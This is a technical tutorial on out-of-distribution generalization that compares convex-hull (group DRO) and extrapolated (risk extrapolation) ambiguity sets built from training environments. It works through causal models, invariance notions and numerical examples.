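# Convex-Hull and Extrapolated Ambiguity Sets Built from Training Environments

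## Environments, worst-case risk and causal interventions

Developers usually fit a machine learning model to data from a few sources and then use it on data from others, such as a new hospital, a new country or a later year. Out-of-distribution generalization, also called domain generalization, is the study of how to train models that predict well on new sources without having data from them. One worst-case approach is to define a set of distributions that the model might meet and train for the worst of them. With data from several sources, the developer can build this set from all mixtures of the source distributions, or extend it some way beyond those mixtures.

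### A classifier that relies on the background

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial image-recognition service on pictures of cows. When the cows were on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a picture of cows on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow.

They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals trigger. The background at each location hardly changes, so a network can easily learn it. They trained a network on ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from locations it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the two error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. So the scenery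 probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and lighting and camera type may matter too. The mix of species was similar in the two groups of locations, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

The problem persists in newer models. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained a small add-on for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on African camera-trap pictures. With the add-on, CLIP reached 84.77% accuracy on African pictures and 16.17% on American ones. They attribute part of the drop to background, lighting and environmental conditions, though the species also differ between the continents. A model can have the same weakness even when its answer is right. In an example from *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), CLIP may recognise a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, by the water around it.

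### Environments, risk and the worst case

An environment is a source of training data, such as one camera location, with its own joint distribution P_e(X, Y) of inputs X and target Y. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which the task is to tell cows from camels using pictures from two countries. In one country 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture, and in the other 90% do. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which suggests that the link may not hold elsewhere. The common practice of shuffling the two datasets together removes this evidence.

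The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P_e.

Here ℓ is a loss function such as the squared error. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard way to train, minimizes the average loss over the pooled data, so each environment counts in proportion to its sample size. If using grass lowers the average loss, ERM will use it.

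Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, separates the observed environments from a much larger collection that contains them. The data may come from ten countries, for instance, while the predictor has to work in all the others as well. An ambiguity set 𝒬 is a precise statement of which distributions that larger collection holds. Given 𝒬, robust training solves the minimax problem

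min over f of max over Q in 𝒬 of R_Q(f),

where R_Q(f) is the risk of f under the distribution Q. The inner maximum finds the distribution on which f does worst, and the outer minimum picks the f whose worst case is mildest.

No predictor does well on every conceivable distribution, so, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) notes, the choice of 𝒬 encodes the developer's assumptions about what the model will meet. With a single data source, a common choice is a ball containing every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. Several environments provide more information, because the differences among them hint at the directions in which a new environment might differ.

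### A model with a cause and an effect

To say which differences are plausible, it helps to describe how the data arise. A structural causal model is a set of equations that generate each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, with the noise terms independent of one another. The smallest useful example has a cause X₁, the target Y and an effect X₂:

X₁ = N₁

Y = X₁ + N_Y

X₂ = Y + N₂

The noise terms N₁, N_Y and N₂ have mean zero and variances v₁, v_Y and v₂. Arjovsky and colleagues and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024, *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*) both use this model, but they differ in which variances they let change between environments.

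Wang and colleagues read X₁ as the animal's shape, X₂ as the background and Y as the label. This reading fits only loosely, because a label does not literally cause a grassy background and a camera records pixels rather than shapes. Arjovsky and colleagues concede the second point, saying that any causation is between the real-world things in front of the camera.

Take a linear predictor f(X) = aX₁ + bX₂. Substituting the equations into Y − f(X) gives the error

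(1 − a − b)X₁ + (1 − b)N_Y − bN₂,

and therefore, with squared-error loss, the risk

R(a, b) = (1 − a − b)²v₁ + (1 − b)²v_Y + b²v₂.

The causal predictor uses only the direct causes of Y, in the way the equation for Y does. Here it has a = 1 and b = 0, and its risk is v_Y.

The formula also shows why ERM does not choose the causal predictor. On the training data, the effect of Y predicts Y far better than its cause does. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version, v₂ is 1, while v₁ and v_Y are both 10 in one environment and both 20 in the other. If the two datasets are the same size, ERM chooses b = 15/16 and a = 1/16, which gives an average risk of about 0.94, compared with 15 for the causal predictor.

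### Interventions, covariate shift and changes in P(Y|X)

An intervention changes one or more equations of the model and leaves the others unchanged. Here, interventions act on X₁ and X₂ and usually leave the equation for Y unchanged. A do-intervention, do(X₂ = c), replaces the whole equation for X₂ with a constant c, so X₂ no longer depends on Y. Photographing every animal in front of the same white sheet would be a do-intervention on the background. An additive intervention keeps the equation and adds a fixed shift or extra noise. X₂ still depends on Y as before, but its values are shifted or vary more. Wang and colleagues work in this additive setting, where environments differ only through the noise that enters the equations.

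The resulting changes differ in which part of the joint distribution they alter. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, with P(Y|X) fixed. Krueger and colleagues call a change in P(Y|X) concept shift. P(X) and P(Y|X) can also change together.

Interventions on X can cause pure covariate shift or can also change P(Y|X). In the three-variable model, the best prediction from both inputs puts weight v_Y/(v_Y + v₂) on X₂ and the rest on X₁. These weights do not depend on v₁, so extra noise in the cause X₁ produces pure covariate shift. Extra noise in the effect X₂ lowers the weight on X₂, so P(Y|X) changes even though the equation for Y stays the same. When X and Y have hidden common causes, an intervention on X leaves the distribution of Y given X and the hidden variables intact but may alter the distribution of Y given X alone, as Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues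 (2021) point out in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. A method that assumes a fixed P(Y|X) can therefore fail under interventions that do not change the mechanism of Y.

### Three kinds of invariance

If some relationship between inputs and target holds under all these interventions, a predictor should use it. "Invariance" has at least three easily confused meanings in this literature.

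Equal conditional distribution means that P_e(Y|Φ(X)) is the same in every environment, where Φ(X) is the set of features the predictor uses. The direct causes of Y have this property if an intervention does not change the equation for Y or its noise. Bühlmann traces that observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Inferring causes from invariance is much more recent and generally requires many environments or extra assumptions.

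Environments share an optimal predictor when the same function of the features Φ(X) minimizes the risk in every environment. This is the aim of Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimization (IRM). For squared error and cross-entropy, the condition is equivalent to the conditional mean E[Y|Φ(X) = z] being equal across environments at every feature value z that they share. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) stress in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this equivalence holds only if the predictor can be any function of the features.

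Equal risk means that R_e(f) is the same in every environment. It constrains only the average loss of the finished predictor. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with the three-variable model, setting v_Y = 1 in every environment and v₁ = v₂ = v, where v varies across environments. For each subset of the inputs, they fit the best predictor in each environment. The table lists the resulting risks at v = 1 and v = 4.

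| Inputs used | Risk of the best predictor | v = 1 | v = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | v + 1 | 2 | 5 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | (v² + v)/(2v + 1) | 0.67 | 2.22 |
| X₁ and X₂ | v/(v + 1) | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Only predicting from the cause alone gives equal risk in both environments, but using both inputs would give a lower risk in either environment.

Environments with equal conditional distributions of Y given the features share an optimal predictor, because the best prediction at each feature value depends only on the distribution of Y there. Environments can also share an optimal predictor when these distributions differ. In the version of Arjovsky and colleagues, the mean of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both environments, but the variance around it is 10 in one and 20 in the other. When the target has only two values, such as cow or camel, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the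 two conditions are equivalent.

Neither condition guarantees equal risk across environments. In the same example, the causal predictor is optimal given X₁ in both environments, but its risk is 10 in one and 20 in the other. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which the distribution of Y given a feature X₂ is the same in every environment, but the best predictor from X₂ has risk 0.47 + 0.09θ. Here θ controls how often an environment produces X₂ = 0, a value that carries no information about Y. An environment with more hard inputs has a higher risk, even if the difficulty of each input is unchanged.

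The causal predictor has equal risk in all environments if interventions leave the mechanism of Y unchanged and the data are homoskedastic, which Krueger and colleagues define as having the same best achievable error at every input. Wang and colleagues omit the homoskedasticity condition and state that the causal predictor has equal risk whenever the conditional distribution of Y given its causes is the same across environments. This holds if the noise in Y is independent of the causes, but the example of Kamath and colleagues shows that it does not hold in general.

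Equal risk does not imply the other two conditions either. Suppose that v_Y = 1 in both environments, that v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 3 in the first, and that v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 1 in the second. By the formula above, the predictor 0.6X₁ + 0.2X₂ has a risk of 0.8 in both. But the best weight on X₂ is 0.25 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, so the environments do not share an optimal predictor. The risk of 0.8 is also lower than the causal predictor's risk of 1, so this predictor would rank above the causal one in a search for the lowest equal risk. Whether equal risk identifies the causal predictor depends on how the environments differ.

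### Invariant risk minimization in outline

IRM chooses features Φ and a function w on top of them to minimize the sum of the training environments' risks, under the constraint that w is optimal for Φ in each environment. This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own optimization. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and adds to each environment's risk a penalty of λ times the squared gradient of that risk with respect to w. The penalty is zero when, to first order, no rescaling of the predictor's output would lower the risk in that environment.

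Requiring that rescaling cannot improve a predictor is a much weaker condition than requiring the predictor to be the best among all functions. Kamath and colleagues show the consequence in a problem with a two-valued label and two inputs. One input agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The other agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Full IRM uses only the stable input and has a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the rescaling version of IRM. Adding more training environments of the same kind does not help the rescaling version.

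### Why the causal predictor's worst case stays bounded

Suppose now that a new environment may bring any intervention on X₁ and X₂ but leaves the equation for Y alone. Under do(X₂ = c), the risk of aX₁ + bX₂ is

(1 − a)²v₁ + v_Y + b²c².

If b is nonzero, a large enough c makes this risk arbitrarily large. If b = 0, a large enough v₁ does the same unless a = 1. Only the causal predictor, with a = 1 and b = 0, has bounded risk. Its error is the noise N_Y, which no intervention on X affects, so its risk is always v_Y.

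The argument does not depend on this particular model. Christiansen and colleagues write the target as Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ is everything else that affects Y. Under an intervention i, the squared-error risk of any predictor g is

E_i[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E_i[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

For g = f, the outer terms vanish and the rest does not depend on i. For any other linear g, an intervention can move X to values where f and g are far apart, which makes the first term arbitrarily large.

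The guarantee fails if the new environment changes how Y arises, for example because a new team labels the pictures by different rules. It also requires the developer to know f at the inputs the intervention produces, which may lie far outside the training data.

The causal predictor is also not always the best choice when interventions are limited. In the earlier example with v_Y = 1 and v₁ = v₂ = v, the predictor 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ has risk (1 + v)/4, which is lower than the causal predictor's risk of 1 as long as v stays below 3. A developer who is sure that v will stay below 3 loses accuracy for no benefit by using the causal predictor. But if the developer chooses the other predictor and is wrong about the limit, the risk can be much higher, reaching 25.25 at v = 100. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor tuned to one set of interventions can do worse than the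 causal function when the real interventions fall outside that set.

In practice the developer isn't given the limit on v, and has to decide from a few environments which unseen distributions training should guard against. In the cow example there are two countries, with 80% and 90% of the cows on grass, and every mixture of the two lies between those figures. The next country may fall in that range, or most of its cows may be on beaches. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains against the mixtures. Risk extrapolation (REx) also allows negative weights on environments, which extends the set beyond those mixtures.

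## Writing down the two ambiguity sets

Group DRO and REx both build their ambiguity sets from weighted combinations of the training distributions. With m environments and a weight w_e for each, a combination has the form

Q_w = Σ_e w_e P_e, where the weights sum to one.

The methods differ only in the smallest weight they allow.

### Mixtures of the environments

For group DRO, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses all combinations with non-negative weights, which form the convex hull of the environments. The weight w_e is the share of test cases that come from environment e. If a model trained on three hospitals is later used on patients from the same three hospitals in unknown proportions, the hull contains every possible test distribution.

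The hull has infinitely many members, but its worst case is easy to compute because risk is linear in the distribution. The risk of f under Q_w is an average of the loss, and averaging over a combination gives the same combination of the averages:

R_{Q_w}(f) = Σ_e w_e R_e(f).

This holds for any loss and any predictor, including a deep network, since f stays fixed while the distribution varies. With non-negative weights, the right-hand side is an ordinary weighted average of the training risks. It can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the worst environment gets all the weight. Therefore

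max over Q in the hull of R_Q(f) = max_e R_e(f).

A linear function on the hull reaches its maximum at a vertex, and each vertex is a training environment, so training for the worst mixture is the same problem as training for the worst environment. ERM's fixed weights correspond to a single point of the hull.

*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) proves the same equality for regret, which is the squared-error risk of f on a distribution minus the lowest risk any predictor in the class could reach on it. Regret is convex in the distribution rather than linear, but a convex function on the hull also has its maximum at a corner. Regret is useful when some environments are noisier than others, because it subtracts the noise that no predictor could remove. Without that subtraction, the noisiest environment can determine the maximum risk.

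Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, object that a developer cannot adjust how conservative the hull is, so the resulting decisions may be too cautious. A developer who expects larger shifts than the training data show also cannot enlarge the hull to cover them.

### Allowing negative weights

The extrapolated set contains all combinations whose weights sum to one and are each at least −α, for a chosen α > 0. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) call these bounded affine combinations in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses λ_min for the smallest weight, so α = −λ_min. Wang and colleagues use γ for α.

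To find the worst case, define v_e = (w_e + α)/(1 + mα). These numbers are non-negative and sum to one, so they are mixture weights. Every permitted weight then has the form w_e = (1 + mα)v_e − α, and the risk becomes

Σ_e w_e R_e(f) = (1 + mα) Σ_e v_e R_e(f) − α Σ_e R_e(f).

Only the first sum depends on v. It is a weighted average, so its maximum is the largest training risk. This gives the objective of MM-REx, the minimax version of risk extrapolation:

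R_MM(f) = (1 + mα) max_e R_e(f) − α Σ_e R_e(f).

At the maximum, v puts all its weight on the worst environment. In terms of the original weights, the worst environment gets 1 + (m − 1)α and every other environment gets −α. Wang and colleagues rearrange the objective as

R_MM(f) = max_e R_e(f) + mα (max_e R_e(f) − average risk).

So MM-REx minimizes the largest risk plus a penalty on how far it exceeds the average. Setting α = 0 removes the penalty and gives group DRO. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) point out in *Risk Variance Penalization* that ERM belongs to the same family if the environments count equally. At α = −1/m, every weight must be 1/m, so the objective is the average risk. Values of α between −1/m and 0 give sets smaller than the hull, so α also provides the adjustment that Li and colleagues find missing.

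Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the worst case over the extrapolated set still occurs at one of only m corners. They doubt that such a set captures the intuition that extrapolating is harder than interpolating. Their doubt seems fair for a fixed predictor, since either worst case can be computed from the m training risks alone. Extrapolating becomes harder when minimizing over predictors, because subtracting risks can make the objective non-convex.

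### A predictor that wins with higher risks

This example uses three predictors for a two-class problem, where the risk is the error rate. The numbers are invented, and the third predictor predicts by coin toss.

| Predictor | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | Worst case over the hull | Worst case at α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.455 |
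| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At α = 0.5 the factor 1 + mα is 2.5. The worst case is 2.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.65 for A and 2.5 × 0.45 − 0.5 × 1.34 = 0.455 for B. MM-REx therefore selects B, although B has a higher risk than A in every training environment. Group DRO selects A. In general, the worst case is 0.40 + 0.5α for A and 0.45 + 0.01α for B, so the ranking flips at α ≈ 0.10. For α ≥ 0.2, A's worst case is no better than the coin's.

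This can be the right choice. Suppose that A identifies animals only by their backgrounds, so it errs on exactly the pictures where the background doesn't fit the animal. Such pictures make up 10%, 20% and 40% of the three environments. A's worst corner has weights −0.5, −0.5 and 2, so the share of misleading backgrounds there is −0.05 − 0.10 + 0.80 = 65%. If a new country has that mix of pictures, A will get 65% of them wrong and B only 45.5%. A's risk was already rising in this direction of shift, and the third environment was the furthest point in the training data.

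Under the same formula, raising the risk in any environment other than the worst one lowers R_MM at a rate of α, which looks perverse. If A's errors in the first two environments rose to 0.40 and its error in the third stayed the same, A's worst case would fall from 0.65 to 0.40, and A would beat B. Group DRO doesn't have this property, because raising a training risk never lowers the maximum. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may try to increase the risk in the environments where the model does best, and they argue that good performance elsewhere can require this.

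### How far the set reaches, and in which directions

Because the weights sum to one, any combination can take the form

Q_w = P₁ + w₂(P₂ − P₁) + … + w_m(P_m − P₁).

Each bracket is a difference between two training environments, so m environments supply at most m − 1 directions of variation, no matter how many inputs there are. Both ambiguity sets use the same directions and differ only in how far they extend along them.

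Krueger and colleagues give a small example with an input X that is 0, 1 or 2 and a target Y that is 0 or 1. The second environment differs from the first only in how often Y = 1 when X = 2. The third has the same P(Y|X) as the first, but twice as many cases with X = 0 and correspondingly fewer with X = 1. Combining the three can exaggerate or reverse either change, but no combination changes P(Y|X = 0). A ball around a single training distribution would let the probability of every point vary separately. REx instead assumes that new shifts will resemble the old ones, though they may be larger, and changing α cannot add a direction of change that is absent from the training data.

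As for the distance, the substitution from the derivation gives

w_e − 1/m = (1 + mα)(v_e − 1/m).

The permitted weights are therefore the hull's weights, enlarged about their centre by a factor of 1 + mα. With three environments, the hull's weights form a triangle, and α = 0.5 makes it 2.5 times as wide. The factor grows with the number of environments, so the same α allows more extrapolation with ten environments (a factor of 6) than with two (a factor of 2).

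In the example of the two countries with 80% and 90% of cows on grass, the extrapolated set at α = 0.5 covers shares from 75% to 95%. To include a country where only 10% of cows are on grass, the developer needs α = 7. Because the set grows equally in both directions, its upper end is then 160%, which is impossible.

The two-country case also shows why a larger α leads to more equal risks. If the countries differ only in the share of cows on grass, a fixed predictor's risk plotted against that share is a straight line through the two training risks. The worst-case risk is the height of the line at whichever end of the set has the higher risk. As α grows, the ends move apart and the slope adds more to the worst-case risk, so training favours predictors with flatter lines. With more environments, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, which Krueger and colleagues call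 the risk plane.

One can put a number on the flattening. Let d be the gap between the largest and smallest training risks. In the penalty, α multiplies the sum of every environment's distance from the largest risk. None of these distances is negative and one of them is d, so

R_MM(f) ≥ max_e R_e(f) + αd.

If a predictor's risks differ across training environments, the right-hand side grows without limit as α does. Krueger and colleagues use this to show that MM-REx enforces equal risks in the limit. With two classes, the difference in risks is also bounded at finite α. Random guessing with equal probabilities has R_MM = 0.5 at every α, so if the model can guess this way, the best predictor must have αd ≤ 0.5. At α = 10, its training error rates can differ by at most five percentage points. In the limit, MM-REx picks the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are equal across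 environments, which is not necessarily the causal predictor.

### Real distributions and signed measures

A combination with negative weights still totals one, but it may give some events a negative probability, in which case it is a signed measure rather than a distribution. For example, it could put 160% of cows on grass and −60% elsewhere.

For two environments with densities p₁ and p₂, the combination (1 + α)P₁ − αP₂ is a real distribution if its density is nowhere negative, that is, if

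p₂(x, y) ≤ (1 + 1/α) p₁(x, y) for every x and y.

*Learning Negative Mixture Models by Tensor Decompositions* (2014) expresses the condition the other way round. If p₂ is at most c times p₁ everywhere, for some c > 1, the negative weight can be as large as 1/(c − 1). Cows off grass are twice as common in the 80% country as in the 90% country, so extrapolating towards more grass is legitimate up to α = 1, where the share of cows on grass reaches 100%. Cows on grass are 1.125 times as common in the 90% country as in the 80% country, so extrapolating towards less grass is legitimate up to α = 8, where that share reaches zero.

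The condition is often much harder to meet. *Simulating signed mixtures* (2024) notes that anything that can occur under a negatively weighted distribution must also be able to occur under a positively weighted one. Camera-trap data don't meet this requirement, because each location has its own background. For two normal distributions that differ in mean or variance, at least one of the two density ratios is unbounded. Every α > 0 then brings signed measures into the set, as happens in the three-variable causal model with normal noise.

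The failure matters less if the predictor f ignores most of the picture, because its risk depends only on the joint distribution of its prediction and the label. That distribution can be valid even when the distribution over whole pictures is not, as with A's 65% of misleading backgrounds.

With more than two environments, the set can contain both kinds of combination. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with two independent binary inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a fixed P(Y|X). In the four training environments, the pair (P(X₁ = 1), P(X₂ = 1)) is (0.4, 0.1), (0.4, 0.9), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.9). They set α = 1/2, which enlarges the set by a factor of 3.

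Consider the corner that extrapolates towards (0.6, 0.9). That environment has weight 2.5 and the other three have weight −0.5 each. The probability that X₁ = 1 is then 0.8, which is possible, but the probability that X₂ = 1 is 1.7. The four input pairs have these probabilities:

| (X₁, X₂) | In the environment (0.6, 0.9) | At the extrapolated corner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.04 | −0.38 |
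| (0, 1) | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| (1, 0) | 0.06 | −0.32 |
| (1, 1) | 0.54 | 1.12 |

Other members of the same set are valid distributions. For example, putting weight 1.5 on (0.6, 0.9), −0.5 on (0.4, 0.9) and zero on the rest gives a valid distribution outside the hull, with P(X₁ = 1) = 0.7 and P(X₂ = 1) = 0.9. The set can extend further in X₁ than in X₂, whose training probabilities are already close to 0 and 1. Because the same α applies in both directions, all four corners of the set are valid distributions only when α is at most 1/21, or about 0.05.

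The worst case can still be calculated with signed measures. A sum that includes negative probabilities can have an ordinary result. In an example by the physicist Richard Feynman, recounted in *Negative Probability* (2024), a state has probability 0.3 under condition A and −0.4 under condition B. If A holds with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the state's overall probability is 0.09. Similarly, Σ_e w_e R_e(f) is a well-defined number whatever the signs of the weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest reading the method as a reweighting of risks rather than of distributions.

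R_MM(f) is still an upper bound on the risk for every real distribution in the set, because the maximum over the whole set is at least as large as the maximum over its real distributions. But the bound may be too pessimistic, and the predictor that minimizes it may not be the best one for the real distributions.

Signed measures also explain why extra errors can lower the extrapolated risk in the A and B example. On a real distribution, a predictor that does worse on some inputs and no better on any others cannot have a lower risk. Extra errors lower the extrapolated risk only if they fall where the combination has negative probability. B can beat A without negative probability, because B can be right on some of the misleading pictures that A gets wrong. But if A gets worse in the first two environments and nothing else changes, its extrapolated risk can fall only because of negative probability.

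The training risks sometimes show that a corner is not a real distribution. At the corner that puts weight 2 on the first environment and −0.5 on each of the others, A's risk is 0.20 − 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, and an error rate can't be negative. But a plausible risk doesn't show that a corner is a real distribution, since a signed measure can also produce one.

For linear predictors with squared error, there is a way to extrapolate without signed measures. The risk then depends only on second moments, which are the expected products of pairs of variables. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, start from the average second moments of two environments and add a multiple c of a matrix built from their difference. Their ambiguity set contains every real distribution whose second moments stay within this bound, in the sense that no linear predictor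 has a higher risk than the bound implies. The worst-case risk of a predictor with coefficients b is

½(R₁(b) + R₂(b)) + (c/2) D(b),

and they construct a real distribution that attains it. Here D(b) is a convex substitute for the risk difference R₁ − R₂. It measures how far b is from a point b* at which the two risks have the same gradient, counting the directions in which the environments' inputs differ most. The price is a narrower method. It handles two environments and linear predictors, and as c grows it approaches b*, where the gradients of the two risks are equal but the risks themselves need not be. At c = 0 it gives ordinary least squares on the pooled data rather than group DRO.

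### Penalizing the variance of the risks

Krueger and colleagues use MM-REx mainly to explain the idea of extrapolation. For practical training they recommend variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), which they found simpler, more stable and more effective. Its objective is

R_V(f) = Σ_e R_e(f) + β Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f)),

where Var is the average squared distance of the risks from their mean and β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0 this is ERM with equally weighted environments.

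The connection to MM-REx is clearest with two environments. Let d = |R₁ − R₂| be the gap between their risks. The larger risk is half of R₁ + R₂ + d, and the variance is d²/4. Substituting these, and doubling the MM-REx objective to put both on the same scale, gives

2R_MM = R₁ + R₂ + (1 + 2α) d

R_V = R₁ + R₂ + (β/4) d².

MM-REx and V-REx both start from the summed risks and add a penalty on the gap between them. MM-REx penalizes the absolute value of the gap, and V-REx penalizes its square. Group DRO also has a gap penalty, with coefficient 1. The gradient of an absolute penalty stays the same size however small the gap is, so MM-REx can make two risks exactly equal at a finite α. V-REx usually leaves a small difference at any finite β, because the gradient of a squared penalty shrinks as the gap closes. But that gradient changes smoothly near equality, and Krueger and colleagues suspect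 that this is why V-REx trained more stably.

With three or more environments, MM-REx and V-REx differ in more than the shape of the penalty. The MM-REx objective depends only on the largest risk and the sum of the risks, so it has the same value for the risks 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 as for 0.2, 0.2, 0.5. V-REx gives the second set a smaller penalty because its variance is 0.020 rather than 0.027. A higher training risk lowers the MM-REx objective in every environment except the worst, but it lowers the V-REx objective only where the risk is more than m/(2β) below the average.

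Xie and colleagues find a closer relative of MM-REx by penalizing the standard deviation of the risks instead of the variance. Suppose the weights still sum to one but, rather than having a lower limit, must lie within a distance r of equal weights. The worst case is then

average risk + r√m × standard deviation of the risks.

The standard-deviation penalty is a worst-case risk over a ball of weights, whereas MM-REx takes the worst case over an enlarged simplex. For two environments, the ball and the simplex are both line segments, and the two objectives coincide. Xie and colleagues describe the two objectives as equivalent in general, but for more than two environments they match each predictor to its own radius, which is weaker than showing that one fixed radius gives the same objective for all predictors. The V-REx penalty equals the standard deviation times a factor that grows with the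 standard deviation, so no single ball of weights corresponds to a given β.

β is harder to interpret than α because its effect depends on the scale of the loss. Doubling the loss doubles the summed risks but quadruples their variance. α sets how negative a weight may be, whatever the units of the loss. In the A and B example, B has the lower V-REx objective once β exceeds about 41, and the lower MM-REx objective once α exceeds about 0.10.

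As β tends to infinity, the V-REx objective also grows without limit for any predictor with unequal training risks, so it enforces the same equality as MM-REx. Krueger and colleagues illustrate the approach to that limit with Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data, but the link between colour and label is reversed in the test data. As they increased β, the risk varied less across versions of the data with different links between colour and label. Of the values they plotted, β = 100 gave the lowest worst-case training risk, so that model was the best of them by the group DRO criterion. Larger values raised the training risks further but made the model rely less on colour.

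## Checking which interventions each set covers

A developer who fears a particular intervention can check whether either set would guard against it. The check looks for weights w_e that sum to one and reproduce the test distribution from the training distributions:

P_test = Σ_e w_e P_e.

If some solution has no negative weights, the test distribution lies in the hull. If solutions exist but all have negative weights, the developer takes the one whose most negative weight is closest to zero. The absolute value of that weight is the smallest α for which the extrapolated set contains the test distribution. If there is no solution, no α is large enough.

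For linear predictors with squared error, matching second moments is enough. Let G_e be the matrix of second moments of the inputs and the target in environment e. The risk of a predictor with coefficients b is then (−b, 1) G_e (−b, 1)ᵀ, so any distribution with G_test = Σ_e w_e G_e has the same risk as the combination, for every b. Even this is stricter than necessary. The worst case over the set still bounds the test risk if

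G_test ⪯ Σ_e w_e G_e,

where A ⪯ B means that xᵀAx ≤ xᵀBx for every vector x. In words, no linear predictor has a higher risk on the test distribution than on the combination. For linear predictors, a set covers a test distribution if one of its members satisfies this condition.

Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, prove a result of this type for principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses many variables into a few directions. The worst case over all distributions whose covariance matrix lies in the hull of the training covariances equals the worst case over the training environments. Many of these distributions are not mixtures of the training distributions, so the result goes beyond the usual argument for group DRO. They also applied a worst-case version of PCA to ecosystem measurements from different climate regions, splitting the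 regions into training and test sets 20 times. Compared with PCA on pooled data, it raised the explained variance in the worst test region by a median of 16.6% and lowered the average explained variance over the training regions by a median of 7.5%. The theorem doesn't guarantee the gain in a new region unless that region's covariance, suitably scaled, lies in the hull.

### Noisier inputs

Take the three-variable model again, with v_Y = 1 and v₁ = v₂ = v. The predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has risk

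R(a, b) = v[(1 − a − b)² + b²] + (1 − b)²,

which is linear in v. Suppose that the two training environments have v = 1 and v = 4. A combination with weight w on the noisier one gives every linear predictor the same risk as a single environment with v = 1 + 3w. The hull therefore covers values of v up to 4, and the extrapolated set covers values up to 4 + 3α. With normal noise, an environment with v = 2.5 is not literally a mixture of the other two, but its second moments match those of an equal mixture.

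The set also extends down to v = 1 − 3α, which is negative, and so impossible for a variance, once α exceeds 1/3. These signed measures do not affect the worst case here, because the factor that multiplies v is never negative and the worst case is therefore always at the upper end.

Let V be the largest v in the set. Choosing a = 1 − b removes one term and leaves Vb² + (1 − b)², which is smallest at b = 1/(V + 1). The resulting predictor has risk (v + V²)/(V + 1)² in an environment with noise v. ERM on two datasets of equal size gives the same predictor as V = 2.5.

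| Method | V | Weight on X₂ | Risk at v = 1 | v = 4 | v = 34 | v = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 2.5 | 0.286 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 3.29 | 8.67 |
| Group DRO | 4 | 0.200 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 4.64 |
| MM-REx, α = 10 | 34 | 0.029 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Causal predictor | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Covering v = 100 takes α = 32, but with α = 10 the risk there is still only 1.03, close to the 0.99 that is the lowest any linear predictor can achieve. By the formula, a predictor tuned to V beats the causal predictor even when v exceeds V, as long as v < 2V + 1. That limit is 9 for group DRO and 69 for MM-REx with α = 10. The larger α raises the risk when little changes. At v = 1, MM-REx has a risk of 0.94, compared with 0.59 for ERM.

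### Interventions of a different form

The noise variances of X₁ and X₂, v₁ and v₂, are equal in every training environment, so they are also equal in every weighted combination. No weights can therefore reproduce a new environment with v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 30. But the risk never falls when either variance rises, so the new environment's risk is at most the risk at v₁ = v₂ = 30. The extrapolated set covers this environment once α reaches 26/3, or about 8.7.

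The intervention do(X₂ = 0) is not covered at any finite α, because the training environments only add noise to X₂ and no combination of them cuts its link to Y. With v₁ = 1, the risk under this intervention is (1 − a)² + 1. Group DRO's predictor, 0.8X₁ + 0.2X₂, therefore has risk 1.04, although its worst case over the hull is only 0.80. For any finite α, the worst case over the set is V/(V + 1), which is below 1, while the risk under do(X₂ = 0) is always above 1. The gap becomes small as α grows. With α = 10, the risk under do(X₂ = 0) is 1.001, compared with a bound of 0.971.

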